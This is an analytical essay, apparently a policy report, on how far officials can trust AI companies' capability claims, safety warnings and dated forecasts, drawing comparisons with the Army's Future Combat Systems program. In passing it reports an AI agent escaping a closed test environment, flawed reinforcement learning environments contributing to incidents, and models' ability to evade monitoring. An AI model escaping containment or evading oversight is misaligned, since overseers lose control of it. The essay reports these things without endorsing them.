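Two companies bidding for the same radio contract meet this condition only in part. Each will point out if the other's radio overheats. But if no radio of that type can carry the traffic the Army needs, neither gains by saying so, because the Army might cancel the purchase. Someone else, such as the maker of a different kind of equipment, has to want that fact known.

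FCS had few such opponents in industry. General Dynamics and BAE Systems, which built the Abrams and the Bradley, also had contracts to develop the vehicles that would replace them. An official who listened only to vehicle makers would have heard a lot of disagreement about designs but very little about whether to build the new vehicles at all. The prominent public warnings about the whole program came mostly from people with nothing to sell, such as government auditors.

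### The cost of lying

Most claims fall between cheap talk and proof. A vendor can misstate a test result, but to do so it may have to doctor the data, risk an audit or ask its engineers to sign something they know is false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by adding a cost that grows with the size of the lie.

In the equilibria Kartik studied, nearly every sender exaggerates, but the listener expects this and corrects for it, so on average nobody is fooled. Senders still cannot stop exaggerating, because the listener would also discount a truthful report and end up with too low an estimate. Kartik's example is a stock analyst whose brokerage does business with the company the analyst rates. Such analysts tend to inflate their recommendations because the brokerage wants its clients to buy, but they also earn money and standing by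 being accurate, which limits how much they exaggerate.

This is one reason correcting for a known bias can work. The correction to the Army's estimates, based on the Pentagon cost group's earlier figures, could work only if the Army was about as optimistic the second time as the first. If a speaker loses nothing by exaggerating, nothing keeps the exaggeration at a steady level. If each further step hurts the speaker more than the last, the exaggeration tends to stop at a similar point each time, and a buyer can learn where that is.

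Kartik also found that senders with low or middling quality each exaggerate by a different amount, so a listener can work out the truth from what they say. Those with the highest quality can't go beyond the highest possible claim, so they send the same messages as some senders of lower quality. Superlatives are again the least informative claims. When lying hurts senders more, fewer of them share the top messages and their reports come closer to the truth.

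An agency can therefore make a vendor's claims more informative by making false ones more expensive. In the radio example, suppose the contract required the vendor to refund the purchase price if the network failed, and that this reduced the share of failing vendors who claim success from 60 to 20 percent. The claim would then raise the agency's belief from 20 percent to 54 percent instead of 28, even though the vendor would be no less interested in the sale.

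Lying can also cost a speaker future business by damaging its reputation, but that loss comes later. Suppose a false claim would earn a vendor $10 million now but lose it $50 million in future profit if buyers found out. A vendor that cares only about money will lie if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. If discovery would take ten years, and the vendor discounts later money at 10 percent a year, the $50 million is worth only about $19 million today, and the vendor will lie unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 52 percent.

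Reputation therefore protects a buyer least when a forecast is long-range. The executives who made the forecast may have retired by the time it fails, and they can usually point to something that changed in the meantime. The FCS contract had the same weakness, because it let the contractors earn most of their fee before anyone had demonstrated the prototypes.

A vendor's good record on small matters is also an imperfect guide to how it will behave on large ones. A vendor with $50 million of future business at stake might make a false claim that would bring in $60 million, even if it were certain to be caught. It may have been honest before only because it had never had so much to gain from lying.

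### Speakers who believe their own claims

In these models, the sender knows the truth and chooses what to say about it. But in a project like FCS, the people making the claims often do not know whether the system will work, and many sincerely expect it to.

In the first calculation, if 60 percent of vendors with failing networks announce success, the claim raises the agency's belief to 28 percent whether those vendors are lying or mistaken. But the difference matters a great deal for what the agency should do. Penalties for lying have little effect on vendors who believe their own claims, and these vendors show no signs of dishonesty to look for. A demand for full disclosure produces only the evidence they have, and an optimist may never have run the test that would show the problem. A penalty for failing, such as the refund in the contract, can work better because it gives an optimist a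 reason to check before making the promise.

Discounting for financial interest also misses optimists with no money at stake, such as the Army leaders who set the FCS schedule. A buyer can hear an overoptimistic claim even when no speaker is biased. Milgrom describes this effect, called the winner's curse, in auctions of oil rights. Each bidder honestly estimates how much oil a tract holds, and some guess too high while others guess too low. The winner is usually one of those who guessed too high, so winning suggests that the tract holds less oil than the winner estimated.

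Government contracts have the same problem in reverse. Suppose a radio will cost $100 million to develop, and five companies make honest estimates that are right on average but typically miss by $20 million in either direction. If each bids its estimate and the agency takes the lowest bid, the winning bid will average about $77 million. The agency ends up with an estimate that is almost a quarter too low, even though none of the five companies was biased. A company can avoid this by adding a margin to its bid, just as bidders for oil, Milgrom notes, bid less than their estimates. But it will then lose contracts to less careful rivals.

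Speakers also decide how much to find out. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the expert starts out ignorant and must pay for each trial. They found that a decision maker can be better informed by relying on a slightly biased expert than by doing the research itself, even if the expert is no better at research.

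In one version of the model, the decision maker can see how many trials the expert ran but not their results, and threatens to ignore an expert who ran too few. The expert then runs more trials than the decision maker would have paid for. The paper compares this to American courts, where a judge who finds that an expert witness lacks sufficient facts or data will typically exclude the testimony. An agency could similarly refuse to consider any claim that does not come with a set amount of testing. The model's result holds only when the expert's bias is small, because a heavily biased expert's report conveys too little of what the trials showed.

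### When is it a fallacy to mention the motive?

Critics who bring up a seller's interest are often accused of an appeal to motive, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because of what the speaker gains from it. It is a form of ad hominem argument, which attacks the person instead of the reasoning. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote at length about bias and ad hominem arguments, held that such arguments can be fallacious or reasonable, depending on what they are used to show.

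The distinction rests largely on whether the listener has to trust the speaker. Simple division would have shown that the FCS battery was far too small for "silent watch." If a rival battery company had pointed this out, rejecting the calculation because the company wanted the contract would have been a fallacy, since the division comes out the same whoever does it. But if the rival had said only that its own engineers had tested the battery and found it inadequate, the Army would have had to take its word. The Army could then fairly ask what the company stood to gain, because that affects how likely the company would be to make the claim if it were false, though the motive could not show that the battery was adequate.

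Many claims combine an argument with testimony. A vendor might use figures from its own tests to show that its radio is the cheapest per mile of range. A reader can check the arithmetic but has to trust the vendor for the figures. The vendor also chose the measure, and another radio might do better on a different one, such as cost per message delivered. The vendor's interest in a sale is a good reason to ask for other comparisons, but not to assume how they would turn out.

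Walton regarded bias as a fault only in some settings. People expect a salesperson or a defense lawyer to argue for one side, and they take that into account. Bias becomes a problem when someone argues for one side while appearing to take part in a neutral inquiry, because listeners then trust the argument more than they would trust an advocate's. By this standard, a lead systems integrator like Boeing is in an unusually difficult position, because it both advises the buyer and sells to it.

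## What do AI companies gain from their claims, and how like an integrator are they?

Boeing and SAIC had one customer for Future Combat Systems and one obvious financial interest, a fee of up to $2.3 billion. AI companies address investors, job applicants, customers and legislators, often in the same essay. Some of these readers reward a company for making its models sound powerful, while others may punish it for doing so.

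### Reasons to sound powerful

The largest sums come from investors. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion total addressable market, the revenue it could earn if it sold to every possible customer. This was two months before the company listed its shares in November 2026. The world economy produces somewhat more than $110 trillion a year, so the figure makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the world's paid work. After the first day of trading, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. At that valuation, a claim that moves the share price by 1 percent changes the company's value by about $17 billion, more than seven times the most that Boeing and SAIC could have earned in fees.

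Listing also raises the legal risk of making some false claims, because US securities law lets investors sue a listed company over false statements that matter to its value. But a 1995 law protects many of a listed company's forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and explains what could go wrong. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does more to deter false claims about what a model can do today than about what the next one will do.

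Government contracts have brought in far less. In mid-2025, the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Together they were worth up to about 1 percent of the $81 billion in shares that Anthropic sold when it went public. When an AI executive makes a bold public claim, it may well be meant for investors rather than officials.

A reputation for taking danger seriously helps with hiring. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they associated it with some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This may well raise standards across the industry, as Amodei intends. It also helps Anthropic compete for engineers. According to Karpf,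 its rivals offer the best engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries.

A company's claims about the power of AI can also affect what governments allow its competitors to do. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, and argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The controls also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has the opposite interest, because the controls cost it sales. Within the United States, Karpf argues, Anthropic wants the government to require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already follows. Its rivals would then bear most of the cost of changing.

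Each company's idea of safety tends to suit its business. OpenAI makes ChatGPT for the general public, and its *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one in which many people share power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public as too dangerous and gave a group of partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, $100 million in credits to use it to find and repair software flaws. This could make a lot of software safer, and it also put the model in front of some very large customers. But the match doesn't show whether the belief or the business came first, because people who think everyone should have AI are likely to join a company that sells it to everyone.

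### Reasons to sound harmless

Other interests push a company to understate what its models can do. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set binding safety rules for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. A company fighting such a bill has a reason to describe the danger as remote.

The threat of liability can either encourage or discourage AI companies from warning about their models. In April 2026, Fortune described Illinois as a battleground between OpenAI and Anthropic as the state tried to settle who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI. If a model helped someone cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers could quote the company's own warnings to show that it knew of the danger, but a company that had given no warning might be accused of hiding it.

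Companies also have to worry about public anger. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that AI companies need to do a much better job of talking about AI. Fortune reported that industry leaders were facing personal attacks at the time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says voters showed in the November 2026 midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI. Democrats, whose leaders have called for legislation, will control both houses of Congress from January.

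Finally, a company may keep quiet about its progress so that rivals do not learn where it stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, giving this as the reason he hesitated before publishing some of the company's internal measurements in November.

An official could be fairly sure that FCS's promoters would underestimate the time and money the program needed. With an AI company, the direction of the bias depends on the claim and the audience. A forecast to investors about next year's products is likely to be too optimistic. A risk assessment that the company must publish before releasing a model may understate what the model can do, because alarming findings could delay the release. An official who discounts everything AI companies say should therefore put less trust in their reassurances as well as their boasts.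 Critics who dismiss the companies' claims as hype rarely discount the reassurances too.

### The comparison with Boeing and SAIC

| | Boeing and SAIC on FCS | Frontier AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for development | The Army | Mostly investors and customers |
| Whether a buyer can try the product | No, since most of it did not exist | Yes, if the company has released it |
| Who runs the tests | The integrator and the Army jointly | The company, outside evaluators it lets in, and governments that test with its consent |
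| Whether rivals can contradict a claim | Seldom, since the main rivals had FCS contracts | Often about whose model is better, less often about AI as a whole |
| How soon anyone can check a claim | After several years | Within days for a released model, after years for a long-range forecast |
| Who shapes the requirements | The Army, with the integrator | Governments, with companies proposing rules and measures |
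| The buyer's own expertise | Too few software and network engineers | Too few AI specialists |

The first two rows are the best reasons to treat AI companies differently. The Army paid for the attempt to build an FCS vehicle even if the vehicle did not work, whereas an AI company's investors lose most of the money if its model does not work. An agency can also try a model on its own documents for an afternoon and replace most of its guesses about the seller's honesty with its own results. It cannot do this when a company describes a model it has not released, as Altman planned to do in his briefings in Washington. The listener then depends on the company about as much as the Army depended on Boeing.

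Testing is a closer parallel. GAO worried that the FCS integrator was too involved in testing its own work. AI companies choose and run most of the tests of their own models before release, and have information that outsiders cannot get. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations. The evaluators are to have about as much access to Anthropic's systems and data as its own risk assessors have. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some of them.

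Karpf doubts that this can work. If Anthropic's funders also pay the evaluators well, the evaluators depend on people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

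His point about authority is persuasive, because a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Amodei has since proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators, a partial remedy that would not by itself solve the problem of pay. The FCS review teams had similar conflicts of interest, though they sometimes gave unwelcome answers.

No AI company has had anything like Boeing's role in writing a buyer's specifications, but the companies do influence what governments ask for. In June 2025, the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels to advise the Army part-time. One was OpenAI's chief product officer, another had been its head of research, and the other two came from Meta and Palantir. They had a say in what the Army thinks it needs, though not in the day-to-day running of a program. The companies may have more influence over safety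 rules. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they agreed to set standards and best practices for making their systems safer. The integrator in the FCS program likewise helped define what would count as success and then worked to achieve it.

The government is short of expertise now, as it was then. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs that pay around $400,000, while the main federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. In March of that year, the General Services Administration closed 18F, an in-house team that helped other agencies build and buy software. An agency does not need many specialists to find out whether a chatbot can summarize its case files, but it does need them to judge a company's argument that an unreleased model is safe.

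Officials can learn about an AI company's weaknesses from its competitors, a source the Army mostly lacked because the main builders of armored vehicles all had a share in FCS. OpenAI and Anthropic want the same customers, so each has reason to expose the other's flaws. When officials compare their models, one of the two companies will usually want them to know which is better. But if the whole technology had stalled, neither company would gain by saying so, and officials would have to learn it from outside evaluators, academics, or companies that had invested in a different technology.

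### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Many critics regard this as salesmanship, though companies do not usually advertise a product by saying it might kill everyone.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, set out a version of this argument that does not accuse anyone of lying. Companies that build very large models need constant investment in chips and data centers, and investors will provide it only if they believe that far more powerful AI is coming. A warning that AI could destroy humanity supports this belief as much as a promise that AI will cure cancer, because both assume that AI will be enormously powerful. The warning also encourages the idea of an arms race with China, which brings government support, and draws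 attention away from the flaws of existing systems and the harm they do. It has these effects even if the speaker is sincere and wants the technology stopped. The institute compared this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes it better known.

The institute also claimed that talk of superhuman AI hid how shallow the models of the day were. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. It also dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test that poorly reflected what the companies promised. The claim about shallowness has held up poorly. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the hardest tier saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high on it to be told apart. But the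 argument about advertising does not depend on the models being weak, because a warning can attract investors to a powerful product at least as easily as to a weak one.

One reply is that many technology leaders who stand to gain a great deal from AI have played down its danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. If warnings of extinction were good for sales, Huang had more reason than almost anyone to give them, since Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out.

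This is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole uses fear to sell AI. It is weaker evidence about any one company, because a young company that needs attention and capital may gain from drama even if an established one gains from calm. Zuckerberg seems to have thought warnings were bad for business. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

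A second reply is that scientists with no product to sell share the concern. The best known are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are among the most cited researchers in any field. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Bengio said that its hacking abilities required urgent international cooperation, Fortune reported. Because they are independent, their concern is hard to attribute to money. But an independent scientist may still rely on a company's evidence. Someone who learns what an unreleased model can do from the company's announcement and then repeats the warning has not confirmed it. Bengio's and Hinton's views are stronger evidence on questions they can assess for themselves, such as whether anyone knows how to control a system much more capable than people.

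The third reply is that warnings invite regulation, which most companies try to avoid. Restrictions on Anthropic's own products followed its warnings about Mythos. Critics answer that the companies welcome a particular kind of regulation. Karpf describes Amodei's plan for slowing AI down as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic. An order to take two new models offline does not seem to fit that description, but Karpf is right that it matters which rules a company supports. A company that asks for audits it already passes gives up much less than one that accepts a limit on its next model.

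### Could anything count against the advertising argument?

Altman's statements fit almost any theory of his motives. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in a 2024 blog post about the future of AI he did not mention extinction. By November 2026, he was again writing about the danger of losing control. A cynic can say that he used fear to get attention for a new company, reassured customers, then returned to fear when Congress seemed likely to act, while a more charitable reader can say that he changed his mind as the evidence changed.

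If alarm counts as marketing because it makes the product sound powerful, and reassurance counts as marketing because it makes the product sound safe, then no statement can count for or against the argument. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a listener should suspect the company exactly as much after hearing a statement as before. Karpf similarly wrote that nobody can read Amodei's essays neutrally. Readers who already trust Amodei see responsible leadership in them, and readers who already think him a huckster see more hucksterism. Karpf himself believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first.

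Supporters of the argument can make it testable by saying in advance what an advertiser would not do. An advertiser would presumably avoid publishing findings that hurt its sales. Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or merely advertising. Suppose also that a sincere company would publish a damaging finding 60 percent of the time, and an advertiser 20 percent. If the company publishes such a finding, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50 to 75 percent. If it hides one, the probability falls to 33 percent. The second case is harder to use because the official has to learn about the hidden finding from someone else.

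Karpf does make such a prediction, that Anthropic will revise its proposals if they get in its way. He would look right if Anthropic restricted its embedded evaluators' access after they reported something embarrassing. It should count against him if the company kept them on and delayed a profitable model because of what they found.

Anthropic's account of itself is also hard to refute. Amodei argues that a careful company can pull the rest of the industry toward better practices, and can do so more forcefully if it is in the lead. On this view, commercial success helps safety. He also cites the times when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead as evidence that the strategy is sincere. So Anthropic can count both winning customers and turning them away in its favor. Amodei admits a tension, since being ahead also speeds up the field. He writes that the company would stop if it came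 to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

Even if a warning were proven to be advertising, it could still be true. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from talk of burglary, but people can find out how common burglary is from police records, without first deciding what the company's motives are.

### The proposals to limit capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's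 control over its future. They also argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, as Pachocki had the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models after pretraining, the first stage of development, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The figures leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

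OpenAI had already slowed down alone, so it stood to gain from common limits that would slow its rivals too. Constantin reported that in September OpenAI had temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, and that it described the pause as having "a real competitive cost." The proposal also came out on the same day as Amodei's essay on legislation. A new Congress was about to arrive, which gave both companies a reason to present their ideas early.

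In 2023, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, had also called for oversight of superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they warned against applying similar standards to technology far below that level, which would have exempted everything OpenAI was then selling. Whether the 2026 proposal would burden OpenAI as little depends on where the first limit falls. Altman and Brockman did not give a number, or say who would check that companies complied and what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is unfair to the idea, but until somebody names a number, a company can agree to it without giving anything up.

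Publishing the measurements did have a downside for OpenAI, because competitors could now see its progress. thezvi thanked the company for publishing them and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who often criticizes the company, said it had shared more than Anthropic had. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own curve. This resembles Milgrom's model, in which each disclosure makes the remaining silence look worse.

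Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised Pachocki's article and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks. The first is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an overall measure of capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

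The second drawback is that companies could cheat. A company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and so stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. thezvi pointed out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from other parts of training. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of what the company released until late 2025. Pretraining has improved sharply since then, so a limit might now be restrictive. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the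 curve could be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this, although OpenAI admits measuring it on only a small amount of text.

Anthropic had interests here too. Kaplan wants companies to track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had begun publishing its own figures on this speedup in September, along with figures on how well it oversees its AI agents. Each company thus recommended a measure it already used. But Kaplan also admitted, against Anthropic's interest, that the company has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, 凤凰网科技 reported.

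Officials can use this exchange without deciding which company is more sincere. Kaplan's main objection relies on loss figures that OpenAI published and on capability scores for models that the public has used, so an outside evaluator could retest the models and check the scores. If the scores are confirmed, the objection is sound even if Anthropic made it to avoid a limit that would have hurt its business. Neither company has offered evidence that outsiders could check in the same way for its promise to respect a limit. Officials could start by asking each company to name the number at which it would stop.

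## Have AI companies' dated forecasts come true?

Officials can check how a company's earlier forecasts turned out, even though they can't yet check a new one. The forecasts worth checking are those that named a date and an outcome outsiders could observe. AI executives have made enough of these since 2024 to show a rough pattern. The boldest mostly failed or came true late, and some of the more modest ones came true on time.

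### Ninety percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He said that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of the code, though programmers would still decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

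Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The Information, a technology news site, took him to mean all code, and that September it asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys to estimate that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code in finished products. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but no other estimate from that time came near 90 percent.

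In October 2025, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a more careful check, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood chose the reading most favorable to Amodei and counted only Anthropic's code. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it concluded that Claude was writing about half of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared code, though a few teams had reached 90 percent. If the count included all useful code, even scripts that an engineer runs once and throws away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

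By then Amodei had said in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first remark. Redwood was more troubled by this than by the missed date, because Amodei had an incentive to suggest his forecast had come true and did not clearly correct the reports.

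Company statements continued to disagree. In January 2026, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, posted that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a company spokesperson put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a measured figure for code merged in May, of which Claude had written more than 80 percent. A footnote explained that company leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more had included scripts and experimental code.

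In the IPO prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the figure from an amended version of the prospectus. The figure is more trustworthy than a remark in an interview because misleading investors carries legal risk.

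If the May and September figures measure the same thing, Claude's share of Anthropic's code passed 90 percent between 14 and 18 months after Amodei's forecast, or eight to 12 months after the last date he gave. Redwood, a critic of the forecast, guessed in October 2025 that it would take nine to 15 months in all, so it too was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. On the looser count that includes throwaway scripts, Amodei may have been only a few months late.

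The delay is much harder to estimate for the world's code as a whole. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29 percent of new Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their work. If AI's share of all code is still well below 90 percent, the forecast is already almost 15 months late.

But the forecast may have come true already. Anthropic reported that GitHub received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, or 19 million a week, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people were still making no more than 19 million a week, software was making at least 93 percent of them, which would mean the forecast came true about nine months late. That inference is shaky, because commits vary in size and not all automated ones contain code that AI wrote.

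Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggests why AI's share of new code could rise so quickly. The technology blog had planned to mock the forecast a year later, but in March 2026 it conceded that AI might well be writing 90 percent of new lines, largely because people were using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. AI can therefore write nine lines in ten while programmers write as much as they did before. Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would not have meant that nine in ten programmers would soon have nothing to do.

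Ignoring the forecast would also have been a mistake. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. In October the figure was about 50 percent. An observer who believed Amodei and expected 90 percent by the fall would have been wrong by about 40 points, and one who dismissed him as a salesman and expected no change would have been wrong by more than 45. A year later, the first observer would have been about right and the second wrong by more than 85 points.

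### The automated research intern

OpenAI's best-known dated goal came from its chief scientist, Pachocki. The Information reported that in October 2025 he predicted the company would have AI able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements."

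OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the goal as an "autonomous" intern, a word that does not appear in the September definition. The definition is reasonable, since human interns also work under direction, but OpenAI itself wrote it, took the measurements and announced the result.

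The company did publish some figures that weaken its claim. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November it estimated how often its agents finish research tasks with no help at all, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

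| Time the task would take a person | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that finishes about a third of day-long tasks alone is much less capable than one that can be left with a three-day task. But OpenAI's definition allowed for help, and a human intern might not do better on the same tasks. Without a test of human interns, the evidence supports little more than the conclusion that OpenAI met a lenient version of its goal on time.

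The company's hiring also provides some indirect evidence. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. He was speaking at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting, and human internships there were likely to be scarce. A cut in internships would be better evidence than Brown's remark, because a company that turns away interns leaves work undone if its model cannot do it. But a company may cut internships for other reasons.

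### Forecasts by other people who build AI

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, one of a yearly series, collects forecasts and grades those whose dates have passed. The table includes several forecasts from that collection, the forecasts above, and one that Amodei made at Davos in January 2026, which Nolan reported.

| Who made it, and when | Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
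|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of the code | September 2025 at the latest | Eight to 12 months late at Anthropic, unsettled elsewhere |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | Models can work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met on METR's tests |
| Pachocki, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measure |
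| OpenAI, 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence this year, or next year "for sure" | End of 2026 | Pending |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Pending |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI," as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Pending |
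| Pachocki, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Pending |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), probably | January 2029 | Pending |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity | 2028 to 2030 | Pending |

Schrittwieser's forecast came true early by METR's measure but has not come true by a stricter one. METR, an outside evaluator, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, and one of Anthropic's models had reached 12 hours by spring 2026. But OpenAI's agents finished only 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them in October.

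OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries was, if anything, too cautious. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent. This result easily counts as a small discovery, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

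Musk's 2025 forecast expires in less than a month and will almost certainly fail. He defined superintelligence as being smarter than any human at anything, but OpenAI's agents still fail at three-quarters of one kind of programming task. His dates have also slipped, as FCS's did. In 2024 he said the goal was a year away, and in 2025 he said it was up to two years away.

The most important pending forecast is the one Anthropic made in its recommendations to the White House. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from almost none in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. Such a large gain in six months supports the forecast, but people still led most of the work a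 few months before the date Anthropic gave.

In 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two." That margin is fair for a forecast about the next decade, but a forecast with a three-to-six-month window could be off by several times the length of that window and still fall within the margin.

### Forecasters with nothing to sell

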